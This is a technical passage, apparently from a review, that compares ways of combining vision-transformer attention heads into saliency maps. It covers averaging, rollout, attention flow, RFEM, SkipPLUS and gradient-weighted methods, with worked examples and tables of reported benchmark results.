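The near-equal faithfulness scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Attention maps are the same whichever class is being explained, so the researchers took the absolute value of each correlation, reasoning that a negative correlation might reflect faithfulness to another class. But absolute values average above zero even when the correlations are noise. If the correlations were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, their absolute values would average 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The reported averages are 0.10 to 0.11, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.09. The three rules may have tied because none of the maps predicted the model's output.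 The researchers did not report the signed correlations, which would help to settle this.

### Four rules on the same 24 heads

Rammohan and colleagues tested four of the rules without a cut-off to see whether averaging explained why large models locate objects poorly in their last layer. Large models have more heads, and averaging more heads that differ tends to produce a more diffuse map.

Their test images came from Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures in which the background is a misleading clue to the breed. For each image, they combined the 24 last-layer heads of the largest DINOv2 model into one map and cut out the 64-pixel square with the most attention, then a 32-pixel square that didn't overlap it. The smallest DINOv2 model converted both crops into vectors, and a simple classifier predicted the breed from those vectors. A map that highlighted the background would give the classifier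 crops with little or no dog in them.

| Rule | Accuracy | Entropy of the map | Attention on the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.3% | 0.920 | 50% |
| Entropy-weighted | 86.3% | 0.917 | 51% |
| Six lowest-entropy heads | 85.7% | 0.856 | 72% |
| Maximum | 85.0% | 0.900 | 58% |

None of the alternatives beat the mean. Entropy weighting barely changed the map, so it could hardly have improved accuracy. Using only the six lowest-entropy heads made the map far more concentrated, but accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The maximum also gave a more concentrated map than the mean and had the lowest accuracy.

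The test could detect badly placed crops, since random crops gave an accuracy of only 38.2%. For this task, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule. Placing the crops with the smallest model's averaged map raised accuracy by 4.7 points, to 91.0%, while the four rules differed by only 1.3 points.

But the two crops cover only about a tenth of the image, so the test mainly measures whether the brightest region is in a useful place. Two rules that produce the same bright region will score the same even if one traces the whole dog and the other shows only its head. The comparison also covers only one model and one dataset, and leaves out the minimum. It gives good reason not to expect a better crop from a sharper map, but is only weak evidence that the rules outline objects equally well.

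### Why a sharper map need not be a better one

The six-head map is also evidence against averaging as the reason for the large model's poor localisation. On ImageNet photographs, that map had an entropy of 0.873, compared with 0.922 for the average of all six heads in the smallest model. The large model's map was now more concentrated than the smallest model's, but its crops had not improved. Rammohan and colleagues concluded that the large model was concentrating its attention on objects other than the main one.

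Entropy doesn't depend on where the attention falls, so selecting heads by entropy can select the wrong ones. In the four-patch example, keeping the two lowest-entropy heads worked well only because the background head had the highest entropy of the three. If most of its attention had been on a single background patch, with weights of (0.05, 0.05, 0.85, 0.05), it would have had the lowest. Averaging it with either foreground head would then give a map with an entropy of 1.11, lower than the 1.19 in the original example, but the share of attention on the object would fall from 80% to 45%.

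Outlier patches cause problems in practice for rules that give more weight to focused heads. A head that puts most of its attention on one uniform patch of sky has very low entropy, so such a rule will give it more weight.

A very sharp map may also leave out part of a large object, which may be fine for placing a small crop but not for drawing an outline.

Sharpness is also easy to increase artificially. Squaring every weight in an uneven map and rescaling lowers its entropy and increases its contrast, but its AUROC stays the same because the order of the patches doesn't change.

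The best evidence for giving focused heads more weight is a gain in classification accuracy. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) compared entropy weighting with a plain average on five text and security classification benchmarks, and entropy weighting raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.7%. The combined attention helped form the representation that the classifier used, so this result doesn't show that entropy weighting makes better saliency maps. It suggests that focused heads can carry more useful information in some models, so entropy weighting is worth testing on images, though it may not help.

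### Which rule to use

The mean is the safest of the five methods for a general view of where a layer attends. It has no settings to tune, it did at least as well as the alternatives in Rammohan and colleagues' test, and a few background heads weaken the map without reversing it. Printing the entropy gap beside the map shows the reader when the average combines very different heads. If close to half the heads may be background heads, separating them before averaging is better.

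The maximum is useful for finding anything that at least one head attends to strongly, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray. Suppose one head of 12 puts 30% of its attention on the label and almost none on the lungs, while the other eleven each put 10% on the same lung patch and 0.5% on the label. The label is then about a third as bright as the lung patch in the mean map, but three times as bright in the maximum map. The maximum shows only that some head attends to the label, so the next step is to find that head and test whether it affects the prediction.

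Taking the minimum across heads is a poor way to find objects when heads specialise, but it can reveal patches that every head attends to. Outlier patches that appear in every head of a layer should stay bright, while most other patches fade.

Lowest-entropy heads are worth trying when the target is small and compact, provided someone has checked where those heads attend. A user with some annotated images can choose *k* on one split and measure the result on another. Entropy weighting also favours low-entropy heads but doesn't discard the others, and comparing its map with the unweighted mean shows whether the weights changed anything.

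Any of these rules can be used with or without discarding low weights. To compare the rules fairly, one should discard the same share of weights under each and also show the maps with no weights discarded.

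## Attention rollout across layers

Attention mixes information between patches at every layer, so a head's attention map in a late layer doesn't show which parts of the image that information came from. Attention rollout is meant to trace it back to the input patches by averaging the heads in each layer and combining all the layers into one map.

### Why one layer is not enough

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, demonstrated the problem in a small language model with six layers of eight heads. They trained it to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it has to rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time, yet its attention was almost uniform above the third layer. Every token may have carried similar information in those layers,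 in which case it mattered little which ones [CLS] attended to.

In an image, a layer-12 map might mark a patch of grass whose token took in information about a cow in layer 11.

### Rollout step by step

In ViT-S/16, with 12 layers of 6 heads and 197 tokens, rollout works as follows:

1. In each layer *l*, average the six 197 × 197 tables of attention weights into one table, $\bar A_l$.
2. Take half of this table and add half of the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This accounts for the skip connection, through which each token keeps its old content when a layer adds new information to it.
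3. Multiply the twelve resulting matrices together, from the last layer to the first.
4. Read the [CLS] row of the product, drop its first entry, and arrange the other 196 in the grid.

In symbols,

$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 \bar A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A_{12}\,\hat A_{11}\cdots \hat A_1$$

The product describes a random walk that starts at [CLS] in the last layer and moves down one layer at a time. At each layer, the walker stays at the same token with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it picks one of the layer's six attention heads at random and moves to a token with the probability given by that head's weights. A patch's brightness in the rollout map is the probability that the walker ends there.

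Some versions add the identity matrix without halving the sum, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) does. This doubles every layer's matrix, so over 12 layers it multiplies the final map by 2¹² = 4,096. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor.

If the model has register tokens, they should stay in the matrices during the multiplication, because information can pass through them, and their columns should be removed afterwards. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), which uses rollout to decide where a robot-control model should zoom in, leaves registers out of the final map because they have no fixed place in the image.

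Rollout is still commonly used. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses it instead of last-layer attention because it follows information through every layer. *SWAM* (2026) uses rollout maps to train a module that estimates which patches matter, so that the model can merge the others and run faster.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method, attention flow, which uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from [CLS] at the top of the network. For a route with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, rollout multiplies them to get 0.2, while flow allows up to 0.4, the capacity of the narrowest pipe. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be added up, and an algorithm has to find the maximum for each input token separately.

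Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with $d n^2$ for attention rollout and with $d^2 n^4$ for attention flow, where *d* is the number of layers and *n* the number of tokens. For ViT-S/16, the second figure is about 466,000 times the first. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments on images because it takes so much computation.

### How well rollout predicts importance

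Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods against an independent measure of each word's importance. They replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the [CLS] token's scores, averaged over 2,000 test sentences.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
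| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did far better than raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens still stand for single words, did almost as well as either. Results were similar on a second measure, based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word), with 0.53 for first-layer attention, 0.54 for full rollout and 0.61 for full flow. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods did poorly, with last-layer correlations of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

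All of these models process text, so the results don't establish that rollout works on images. Chefer and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, from comparing rollout with last-layer attention in ViT-Base, a supervised vision transformer.

| Test on ImageNet photographs | Last-layer attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the outlined object (higher is better) | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Accuracy while removing the brightest pixels first (lower is better) | 24.0 | 20.1 |
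| Accuracy while removing the darkest pixels first (higher is better) | 45.6 | 53.1 |

Rollout outperformed the last layer's attention map in every comparison, but the last layer may have been a weak baseline. Walmer and colleagues found that attention in supervised models matches objects less well in later layers than in earlier ones. The comparisons don't show whether rollout would outperform the map from a well-chosen middle layer.

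Rollout can beat raw attention and still be inaccurate. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small vision transformer to recognise defects on silicon wafers, then applied the deletion test to its maps. The average probability of the predicted class during deletion was 0.211 with rollout and about 0.1 with RISE, which masks the image thousands of times and records the effect on the output. Rollout had therefore missed a good deal of what the model relied on. It did better on the same test than gradient-based maps of three other models (0.43 to 0.53), but that order reversed when the researchers blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero.

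### What averaging the heads does to the product

Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, and pointed out that rollout can also follow heads separately. The effect of averaging is easy to work out. Since $\bar A_l$ is a mean over six heads, the half identity matrix can go inside the mean:

$$\hat A_l = \frac16\sum_{h=1}^{6} B_{l,h}, \qquad B_{l,h} = \tfrac12 A_{l,h} + \tfrac12 I$$

Multiplying out twelve such sums gives one term for every way of choosing one head in each layer:

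$$R = \frac{1}{6^{12}}\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_{12}} B_{12,h_{12}}\cdots B_{2,h_2}\,B_{1,h_1}$$

The rollout map is therefore the plain average of $6^{12}$ (about 2.2 billion) maps, each of which follows one head per layer. Most of these maps mix heads with different roles. Even if five of the six heads in every layer were foreground heads, only 11% of the maps would include no background head.

Rollout correctly mixes heads across layers, but it assigns the wrong weights to the routes between them. Each layer adds its heads' outputs together, so the network does pass information from a background head in one layer to a foreground head in the next. Rollout would be exact if every head copied the tokens it attended to unchanged, at one sixth of their strength, and if nothing else in the layer altered them. But the heads have separate weights, so some of these routes carry much more than others.

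A model with two layers, two heads per layer and three tokens ([CLS], an object patch and a background patch) shows the effect on a map. In both layers, every token gives 0.9 of its attention to the object patch in the first head and 0.1 to the background patch. The second head does the reverse. The average of the two heads gives each patch 0.5, so with the tokens in the order above,

$$\hat A_1=\hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.25\\0&0.75&0.25\\0&0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{[CLS] row of } \hat A_2\hat A_1 = (0.25,\;0.375,\;0.375)$$

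The map is completely flat. The four choices of heads behind it are not:

| Head in layer 1 | Head in layer 2 | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | 90% | 10% |
| Object | Background | 63% | 37% |
| Background | Object | 37% | 63% |
| Background | Background | 10% | 90% |
| Average (rollout) | | 50% | 50% |

The second and third rows also show that the first layer counts twice as much as the second. The walker goes through layer 1 last, so a move there overrides any earlier move. In this example, where all tokens in a layer share the same attention distribution, layer 1 determines the outcome half the time, layer 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. In a 12-layer model of this kind, the last six layers together would determine only 1.5% of the map, even if they contained all the foreground heads.

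Real models are less extreme. Many early heads attend to a patch's neighbours, so a move in layer 1 often takes the walker only a short way and blurs the map slightly. But if an early head attends to the same few patches for every query, those patches can become bright in the rollout map even if no later head attends to them.

### Other assumptions and how they fail

Rollout gives the skip connection half the weight in every layer and for every token. A random walk back through twelve layers therefore takes an average of about six attention steps. If the skip connection carried 90% of each token's content, the walk should average only 1.2 attention steps, and the standard map would be too diffuse. If the skip connection carried less than half, the standard map would trace information back through too few attention steps.

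Rollout also ignores the value vectors. When a head puts a lot of attention on a patch whose value vector is close to zero, it passes on almost nothing from that patch, but the patch still appears bright in the map. Chefer and colleagues found that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. They also objected that attention weights are never negative, so evidence for a class and evidence against it both make a patch brighter, when they should partly cancel out.

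Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention layers and can erase what it contained. Rollout assumes that half of a token's content survives each layer, but the outlier patches that Darcet and colleagues studied seem to lose much of theirs. Where this happens, rollout gives too much credit to the patch's own position, and the map shows a bright cell on empty sky or wall.

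A rollout map is the same for every class, as are the head maps it combines. One way to make it class-specific is to add gradients to the product, as methods such as GMAR do.

The method needs attention matrices that connect all the tokens. Jia and colleagues did not apply it to Swin, because its windows don't connect every pair of patches and it has no [CLS] token to start from.

### Maximum and minimum need rescaled rows

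Each row of an attention table sums to 1, and averaging or multiplying such tables preserves these row sums. According to the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical AI, this property makes the scores a distribution over the tokens. Taking the maximum or minimum across heads breaks it.

In the four-patch example from the previous section, the maximum across the three heads sums to 2.3 before rescaling, and the minimum sums to 0.3. When a token's heads agree, both sums are near 1. Without rescaling, the maximum therefore gives extra weight to routes through tokens whose heads disagree, and the minimum gives them less. These differences build up from layer to layer.

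The order of rescaling and adding the identity matrix also matters. The code documented by OpenXAIProject adds half the identity matrix first and then rescales each row to sum to 1, so the skip connection no longer gets half of the total. In the example, its share is 30% when the heads are combined by maximum and 77% when they are combined by minimum. Rescaling the combined attention before adding the identity keeps the share at 50% for every token.

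Discarding low weights causes the same problem. If the discarded weights hold 40% of a token's attention, the skip connection's share rises from 50% to 62.5%. The same library's defaults combine both effects by taking the minimum and discarding 90% of the weights.

### Filtering the heads: RFEM

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, tried to keep the heads apart. Their method, RFEM, has three steps:

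1. Multiply each head's own matrices through the layers, with the identity matrix added for the skip connection. Head 1 of each layer goes with head 1 of the next, head 2 with head 2, and so on. In ViT-Base, which has 12 heads per layer, this gives 12 tables.
2. In each table, find the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the values. Set every value of at least $\mu_h + K\sigma_h$ to 1 and the rest to 0.
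3. Add up the 12 filtered tables, each weighted by its largest value before filtering, and read the [CLS] row.

The filter is meant to stop heads with nearly flat maps from diluting the others. Ayyar and colleagues compared the results with two datasets of where people look. MexCulture has eye-tracking data for 284 photographs of Mexican buildings. SALICON contains scenes with several objects, for which people moved a mouse to the places they were looking at. The researchers used 1,000 of its images.

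| | MexCulture: rollout | MexCulture: RFEM | SALICON: rollout | SALICON: RFEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human attention | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| AUROC for the 5% most viewed pixels | 0.702 | 0.773 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |

RFEM's maps matched human attention better than rollout's on both collections, but they were more faithful only on MexCulture and about equally faithful on SALICON. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Ayyar and colleagues used a score that compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first. RFEM scored 8.05 and rollout no more than 7.90, while random maps scored 0.02 and a blob in the centre of the image scored 1.26. They did not report how well the central blob matched human attention, which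 would have been a useful check because people tend to look at the middle of a photograph.

RFEM takes only slightly longer than rollout, at 0.012 seconds per image against 0.011, but it needs a value for *K*. On MexCulture, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and results got worse at −0.5 and at 1.5 or more. The researchers also used MexCulture to compare the methods, so RFEM's lead on that dataset may be slightly overstated.

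The first step has a deeper problem, which is that the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 in one layer, along with all their weights, would change neither the model's outputs nor the rollout map. RFEM's map could change, because head 3 of the layer below would now be multiplied with a different head. RFEM's 12 tables follow only 12 of the 12¹² (about 8.9 trillion) possible choices of one head per layer, and nothing in the model marks those 12 as special. Shuffling the numbering several times would show how much the map varies.

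It isn't clear that RFEM's gains come from keeping heads separate, because the method also turns each table into ones and zeros, and Ayyar and colleagues did not apply the same filter to an ordinary rollout. If filtered rollout performed equally well, the benefit would come from removing low values rather than from keeping the heads separate.

*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) avoids this numbering problem in its version of rollout, which is for models that process both video and text. It weights each head in a layer by how strongly the head attends to the visual tokens. Each choice of heads in the expansion above then counts in proportion to the product of its heads' weights. In an ordinary vision transformer, almost all tokens are patches, so this weighting would mainly reduce the influence of heads that attend to [CLS] or the registers.

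### Dropping the early layers: SkipPLUS

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, argue that rollout's main fault is how it combines layers. Their first replacement for rollout, PLUS, starts an attribution method at each layer in turn, runs it to the end of the network, and adds up the resulting maps. With attention maps, this amounts to adding the layers, whereas rollout multiplies them. SkipPLUS does the same but starts at the middle layer, so in a 12-layer model it uses only the last six.

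One reason to avoid the product is that multiplying many small numbers can give a result close to zero. Mehri and colleagues saw this when they applied rollout to ALTI, a method that scores how much each token contributes to the next layer's tokens. On one model, the maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than random ones. Plain attention rollout can't fail in quite this way because its rows always sum to 1, but its repeated averaging tends to flatten the map.

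The researchers tested three models: the 24-layer EVA Large, a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, and a ViT-Base trained on bone X-rays. They removed patches from the input instead of painting over them, so they did not have to choose a fill colour. PLUS and SkipPLUS improved both faithfulness and agreement with object outlines for attention maps and several related methods. Combining SkipPLUS with DecompX, which also accounts for the value vectors and feed-forward layers, gave the best results overall.

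Comparing PLUS with SkipPLUS separates the effect of summing the layers from that of dropping the early ones. PLUS alone helped, so part of the gain came from replacing the product with a sum. Dropping the early layers improved plain attention further, but GlobEnc, another method that uses more than the attention weights, did better with all the layers kept. An appendix to *SkipPLUS* tests other starting layers and reports that either the first or the middle layer was always close to the best. It also reports that GenAtt, which already weights attention by gradients, gained nothing from PLUS or SkipPLUS.

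SkipPLUS doesn't separate or filter heads, so none of its improvement can come from recovering head specialisation. RFEM keeps all the layers, so its improvement can't come from dropping any. Nobody has tested the two changes together on the same images, and the published scores aren't comparable. A direct test would build a map for each of the four combinations of heads (averaged or weighted) and layers (all or only the later half), and apply the same cut-off to each map.

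Dropping early layers also has a drawback that such scores may not measure. A map that starts at layer 7 traces information back only to the layer-7 tokens and treats each one as representing its own patch. Six layers of attention have already mixed those tokens, so the map partly reintroduces the problem that rollout was meant to solve.

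## Weighting heads by gradients and relevance

Given a photograph of a dog and a cat, a classifier produces separate scores for "dog" and "cat", but head maps and rollout maps are the same for both classes. Showing which animal supports which score requires information from the classifier, usually a gradient, which measures how a class score responds to small changes inside the network.

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, measured how much various saliency maps depend on the class. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs containing several labelled objects and a DINO model with a classifier trained on top. For each photograph, they made one map for the class under test and one for another class in it. They then blurred pixels in the order given by each map and compared how well the two orders predicted the effect on the first class's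 score. A map that ignores the class should score 0, and the averaged attention map did. A gradient-weighted attention method scored 293, and their own method, CDAM, scored 739. CDAM multiplies the tokens entering the last attention layer by their gradients, so a map can be class-specific without weighting heads.

### What the gradient adds

Let $y_c$ be the model's score for class *c* before the final softmax turns scores into probabilities, and let $a_{h,j}$ be the weight that [CLS] gives to patch *j* in head *h*. The layer multiplies this weight by the patch's value vector $v_{h,j}$ and the head's block of the output projection $W^O_h$, so

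$$G_{h,j} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_{h,j}} = (v_{h,j}W^O_h)\cdot g_c$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's output at [CLS]. If $G_{h,j}$ is 3, raising the attention weight from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the class score by about 0.03. If it is −6, the same change lowers the score by about 0.06.

The gradient therefore includes the value vector and output projection, which a plain attention map leaves out. It also differs between classes, because $g_c$ does. One backward pass gives the gradients for every head in every layer, but each class needs its own pass.

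One can use these gradients to weight the entries inside each head's map before averaging the heads, or reduce each head's gradients to a single number that weights its whole map. If a head attends to both the dog and the cat, weighting the entries can keep the dog and remove the cat, while a single weight brightens or dims both.

### Relevance times gradient

Chefer and colleagues weighted the entries. They combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each output among the inputs that produced it. For a vision transformer, their method works as follows:

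1. Propagate relevance back from the class score, and record how much reaches each attention weight in each head.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the same attention weights.
3. Multiply relevance by gradient, entry by entry, and set negative products to zero.
4. Average the resulting tables over the heads of each layer and add the identity matrix for the skip connection.
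5. Multiply the layers together, as in rollout, and read the [CLS] row.

With $R_{l,h}$ for the relevance in head *h* of layer *l*, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and a superscript plus for removing negatives, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\bar A_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(G_{l,h}\odot R_{l,h}\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L\cdots\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

Step 1 needs special rules for two operations. When a head multiplies attention by values, the basic rule assigns the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. At a skip connection, the two inputs can receive very large relevances of opposite sign that cancel only when added. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevances in both cases so that the total stays constant.

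Step 4 takes a plain average over the heads, but the important weighting happens before it. A head whose products are all negative contributes nothing to the average, while one with large positive products contributes a lot.

The table compares their method's scores with the ViT-Base scores for last-layer attention and rollout from the previous section. The last two columns again give accuracy in percent as pixels are removed.

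| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | Brightest pixels removed first (lower is better) | Darkest pixels removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, plain mean | 46.4 | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Last layer, one gradient weight per head | 40.8 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Rollout | 55.4 | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Relevance × gradient, last layer only | 59.9 | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Relevance × attention, all layers | 59.9 | 18.2 | 52.9 |
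| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 62.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 |

In 2020, the full method beat rollout on all three measures. It kept most of its gain in overlap when it used only the last layer, so the gain came mainly from weighting the entries rather than multiplying the layers. Replacing the gradient with attention lowered overlap by only about two points.

The second row shows an adaptation of Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks, that treats each head's map as a channel and weights it by its average gradient. It did worse than the plain mean on every measure, so other methods that give each head one weight may also do poorly.

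In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) made nearly the same comparison on four sizes of OpenCLIP. The weighted version and the plain mean used the same last-layer [CLS] maps and differed only in the head weights. When the brightest pixels were removed first, the head weights worsened the score by 7 to 14 points at every size. The weights improved a separate localisation score, but only from below 2 to no more than 6 out of 100.

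One likely reason is that an average gradient gives equal importance to the patches a head attends to and those it ignores. A negative average also reverses the brightness of the head's map, so its brightest patches become the darkest.

### One weight from the size of the gradients

Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, avoided negative weights by using the size of each head's gradients. They add up either the absolute values (the L1 norm) or the squares, and in the second case take the square root (the L2 norm):

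$$s_h = \sum_{i,j}|G_{h,ij}| \quad\text{or}\quad s_h = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{h,ij}^2}, \qquad w_h = \frac{s_h}{\sum_{h'}s_{h'}}$$

The rollout then multiplies each head's attention map by its weight $w_h$. The L2 norm favours heads with a few very large gradients more than the L1 norm does.

Jo and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Large on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel images in 200 classes, after enlarging the images to 224 pixels. Besides running insertion and deletion tests, they measured how the model's confidence changed when it saw only what the map highlighted. "Average drop" is the mean percentage by which confidence fell, and "average increase" is the percentage of images on which it rose.

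| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beat rollout on every measure, although the gain in insertion was only 0.2 points. Grad-CAM still did better on average increase and deletion.

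The comparison with rollout may not fully isolate the effect of the head weights. The paper defines rollout as a product of terms $A_l + I$, while GMAR's pseudocode multiplies by the weighted attention first and then adds a multiple of the identity. When expanded, the two products include different paths through the skip connections. Running GMAR's code with equal head weights would show how much the gradients contribute, but Jo and colleagues don't report that test.

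The pseudocode also computes one set of head weights and uses it in every layer. Head 3 of layer 1 therefore gets the same weight as head 3 of layer 20, even though heads are numbered arbitrarily. If the real code does this too, separate weights for each layer would be an obvious improvement.

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, combined an L1 head weight with weighting inside each head. For each layer, the map is

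$$M_l = \sum_h w_{l,h}\left(A_{l,h}\odot \nabla A_{l,h}\right)^+, \qquad w_{l,h}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|\nabla A_{l,h,ij}|}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{i,j}|\nabla A_{l,h',ij}|}$$

FocusViT adds up these maps from a starting layer onwards, choosing the layer that gives the best insertion or deletion score on validation images.

The paper defines $\nabla A$ as the gradient of the loss, which falls when the score of the correct class rises. With this definition, removing the negative products would keep the attention that makes the correct prediction less likely. Elsewhere the paper refers to sensitivity to class scores, so the code may use the gradient of the class score or reverse the sign of the loss gradient. Anyone reimplementing the formula should check the sign.

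Ali and colleagues trained ViT-Base on five image collections covering flowers, dogs, pets, indoor scenes and general objects. They measured the correlation between a region's importance in the saliency map and the effect of changing that region.

| Images | Rollout | FocusViT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Dogs | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| General objects | 0.015 | 0.156 |
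| Pets | 0.024 | 0.064 |

FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five, but four of its scores were below 0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Its maps therefore predicted very little of the model's behaviour on this measure. The paper states that weighting heads gives sharper and more class-specific maps than treating them equally, but it reports no numbers to support this. The gains could equally come from the choice of layers or from the gradients inside each head.

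### Adding focus and dropping weak heads

GradSkip, which Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, gives each head a weight based on both its gradients and how concentrated its attention is. The gradient part is

$$g_h = \sum_{i,j}A_{h,ij}\,\lVert\nabla O_j\rVert$$

where $\nabla O_j$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to token *j*'s output from the layer, rescaled so that no layer dominates. A head scores highly if it attends to tokens that strongly affect the class score in either direction. If a head's $g_h$ is below a fraction γ of the largest in its layer, GradSkip sets it to zero.

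The second part is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, a measure of inequality that is 0 for even attention and close to 1 when a few weights hold almost everything. After rescaling both parts to sum to 1 over the heads, GradSkip mixes them:

$$\omega_h = \alpha\,\tilde g_h + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde s_h$$

Here $\tilde g_h$ is the gradient part and $\tilde s_h$ the Gini part. Buratti and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.25. In the formula as printed, a head below the cut-off loses the gradient part of its weight but keeps the Gini part.

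GradSkip then passes relevance backwards through the weighted attention. It also estimates how much relevance should go through the skip connection for each layer and image, whereas rollout always uses one half. It uses only patch tokens, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving out [CLS] may lose useful information in standard models.

Each method's overall score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, measured on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With removed pixels set to the mean colour, GradSkip scored 0.45 on ViT-Base and 0.47 on DeiT-Base, while Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.29 on both. The next-best method, MUTEX, scored 0.43 and 0.44 but needed about 14 times as much computation. GradSkip also scored highest with both models on BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images.

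Unlike GMAR and FocusViT, GradSkip includes tests that change only the head weights. The scores below are for ViT-Base, again with the mean colour.

| Setting | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Gini part only (α = 0) | 0.33 |
| Gradient part only (α = 1) | 0.35 |
| Both, no cut-off (γ = 0) | 0.37 |
| Both, cut-off at 25% | 0.45 |
| Both, cut-off at 50% | 0.38 |
| Both, cut-off at 100% | 0.32 |

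Changing the head weights moves GradSkip's score by up to 0.13, but the improvement depends on a narrow range of settings. Without the cut-off, GradSkip would have tied with Finer-CAM, another gradient-based method, at 0.37. The best settings gave the same scores as the main results, and both sets of images came from ImageNet's validation set, so the researchers may have tuned the settings on the images they used for the comparison. Anyone using another model will probably need to tune them again.

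In another test, keeping only the quarter of heads with the highest Gini coefficients improved the score by an average of 0.264 over using all heads, while keeping the quarter with the lowest made it worse by 0.091. This suggests that focused heads are more useful, although Rammohan and colleagues gained nothing from selecting low-entropy heads in the large DINOv2 model. Both results may hold, since the models and tasks differ. However, the gain of 0.264 is hard to reconcile with the table. Adding it to 0.33, the score for the Gini part alone, would give 0.59, well above the score for the full method, so this test probably used a different baseline.

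### The sign problem

A norm discards the sign of the gradients. A head whose attention strongly lowers the dog score has large negative gradients, so it gets a large weight in the map for "dog".

Suppose the image has three patches, showing the dog, the cat and some grass. Each of three heads attends mostly to one patch, and we take the gradients of the dog score.

| Head | Attention (dog, cat, grass) | Gradients | Norm weight | Positive-part weight |
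|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (3, 0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, −6, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The L1 and L2 norms are equal here because each head has only one non-zero gradient. The positive-part weight adds up only a head's positive gradients. Both kinds of weight then sum to 1 over the heads, and the combined maps are:

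| Rule | Dog | Cat | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Norm weight | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Positive-part weight | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Positive entries of attention × gradient, then mean | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

With norm weights, the cat is the brightest patch in a map meant to explain "dog". The plain mean does better, making the two animals equally bright. Positive-part weights make the dog brighter than the cat, and weighting the entries removes the cat from the map.

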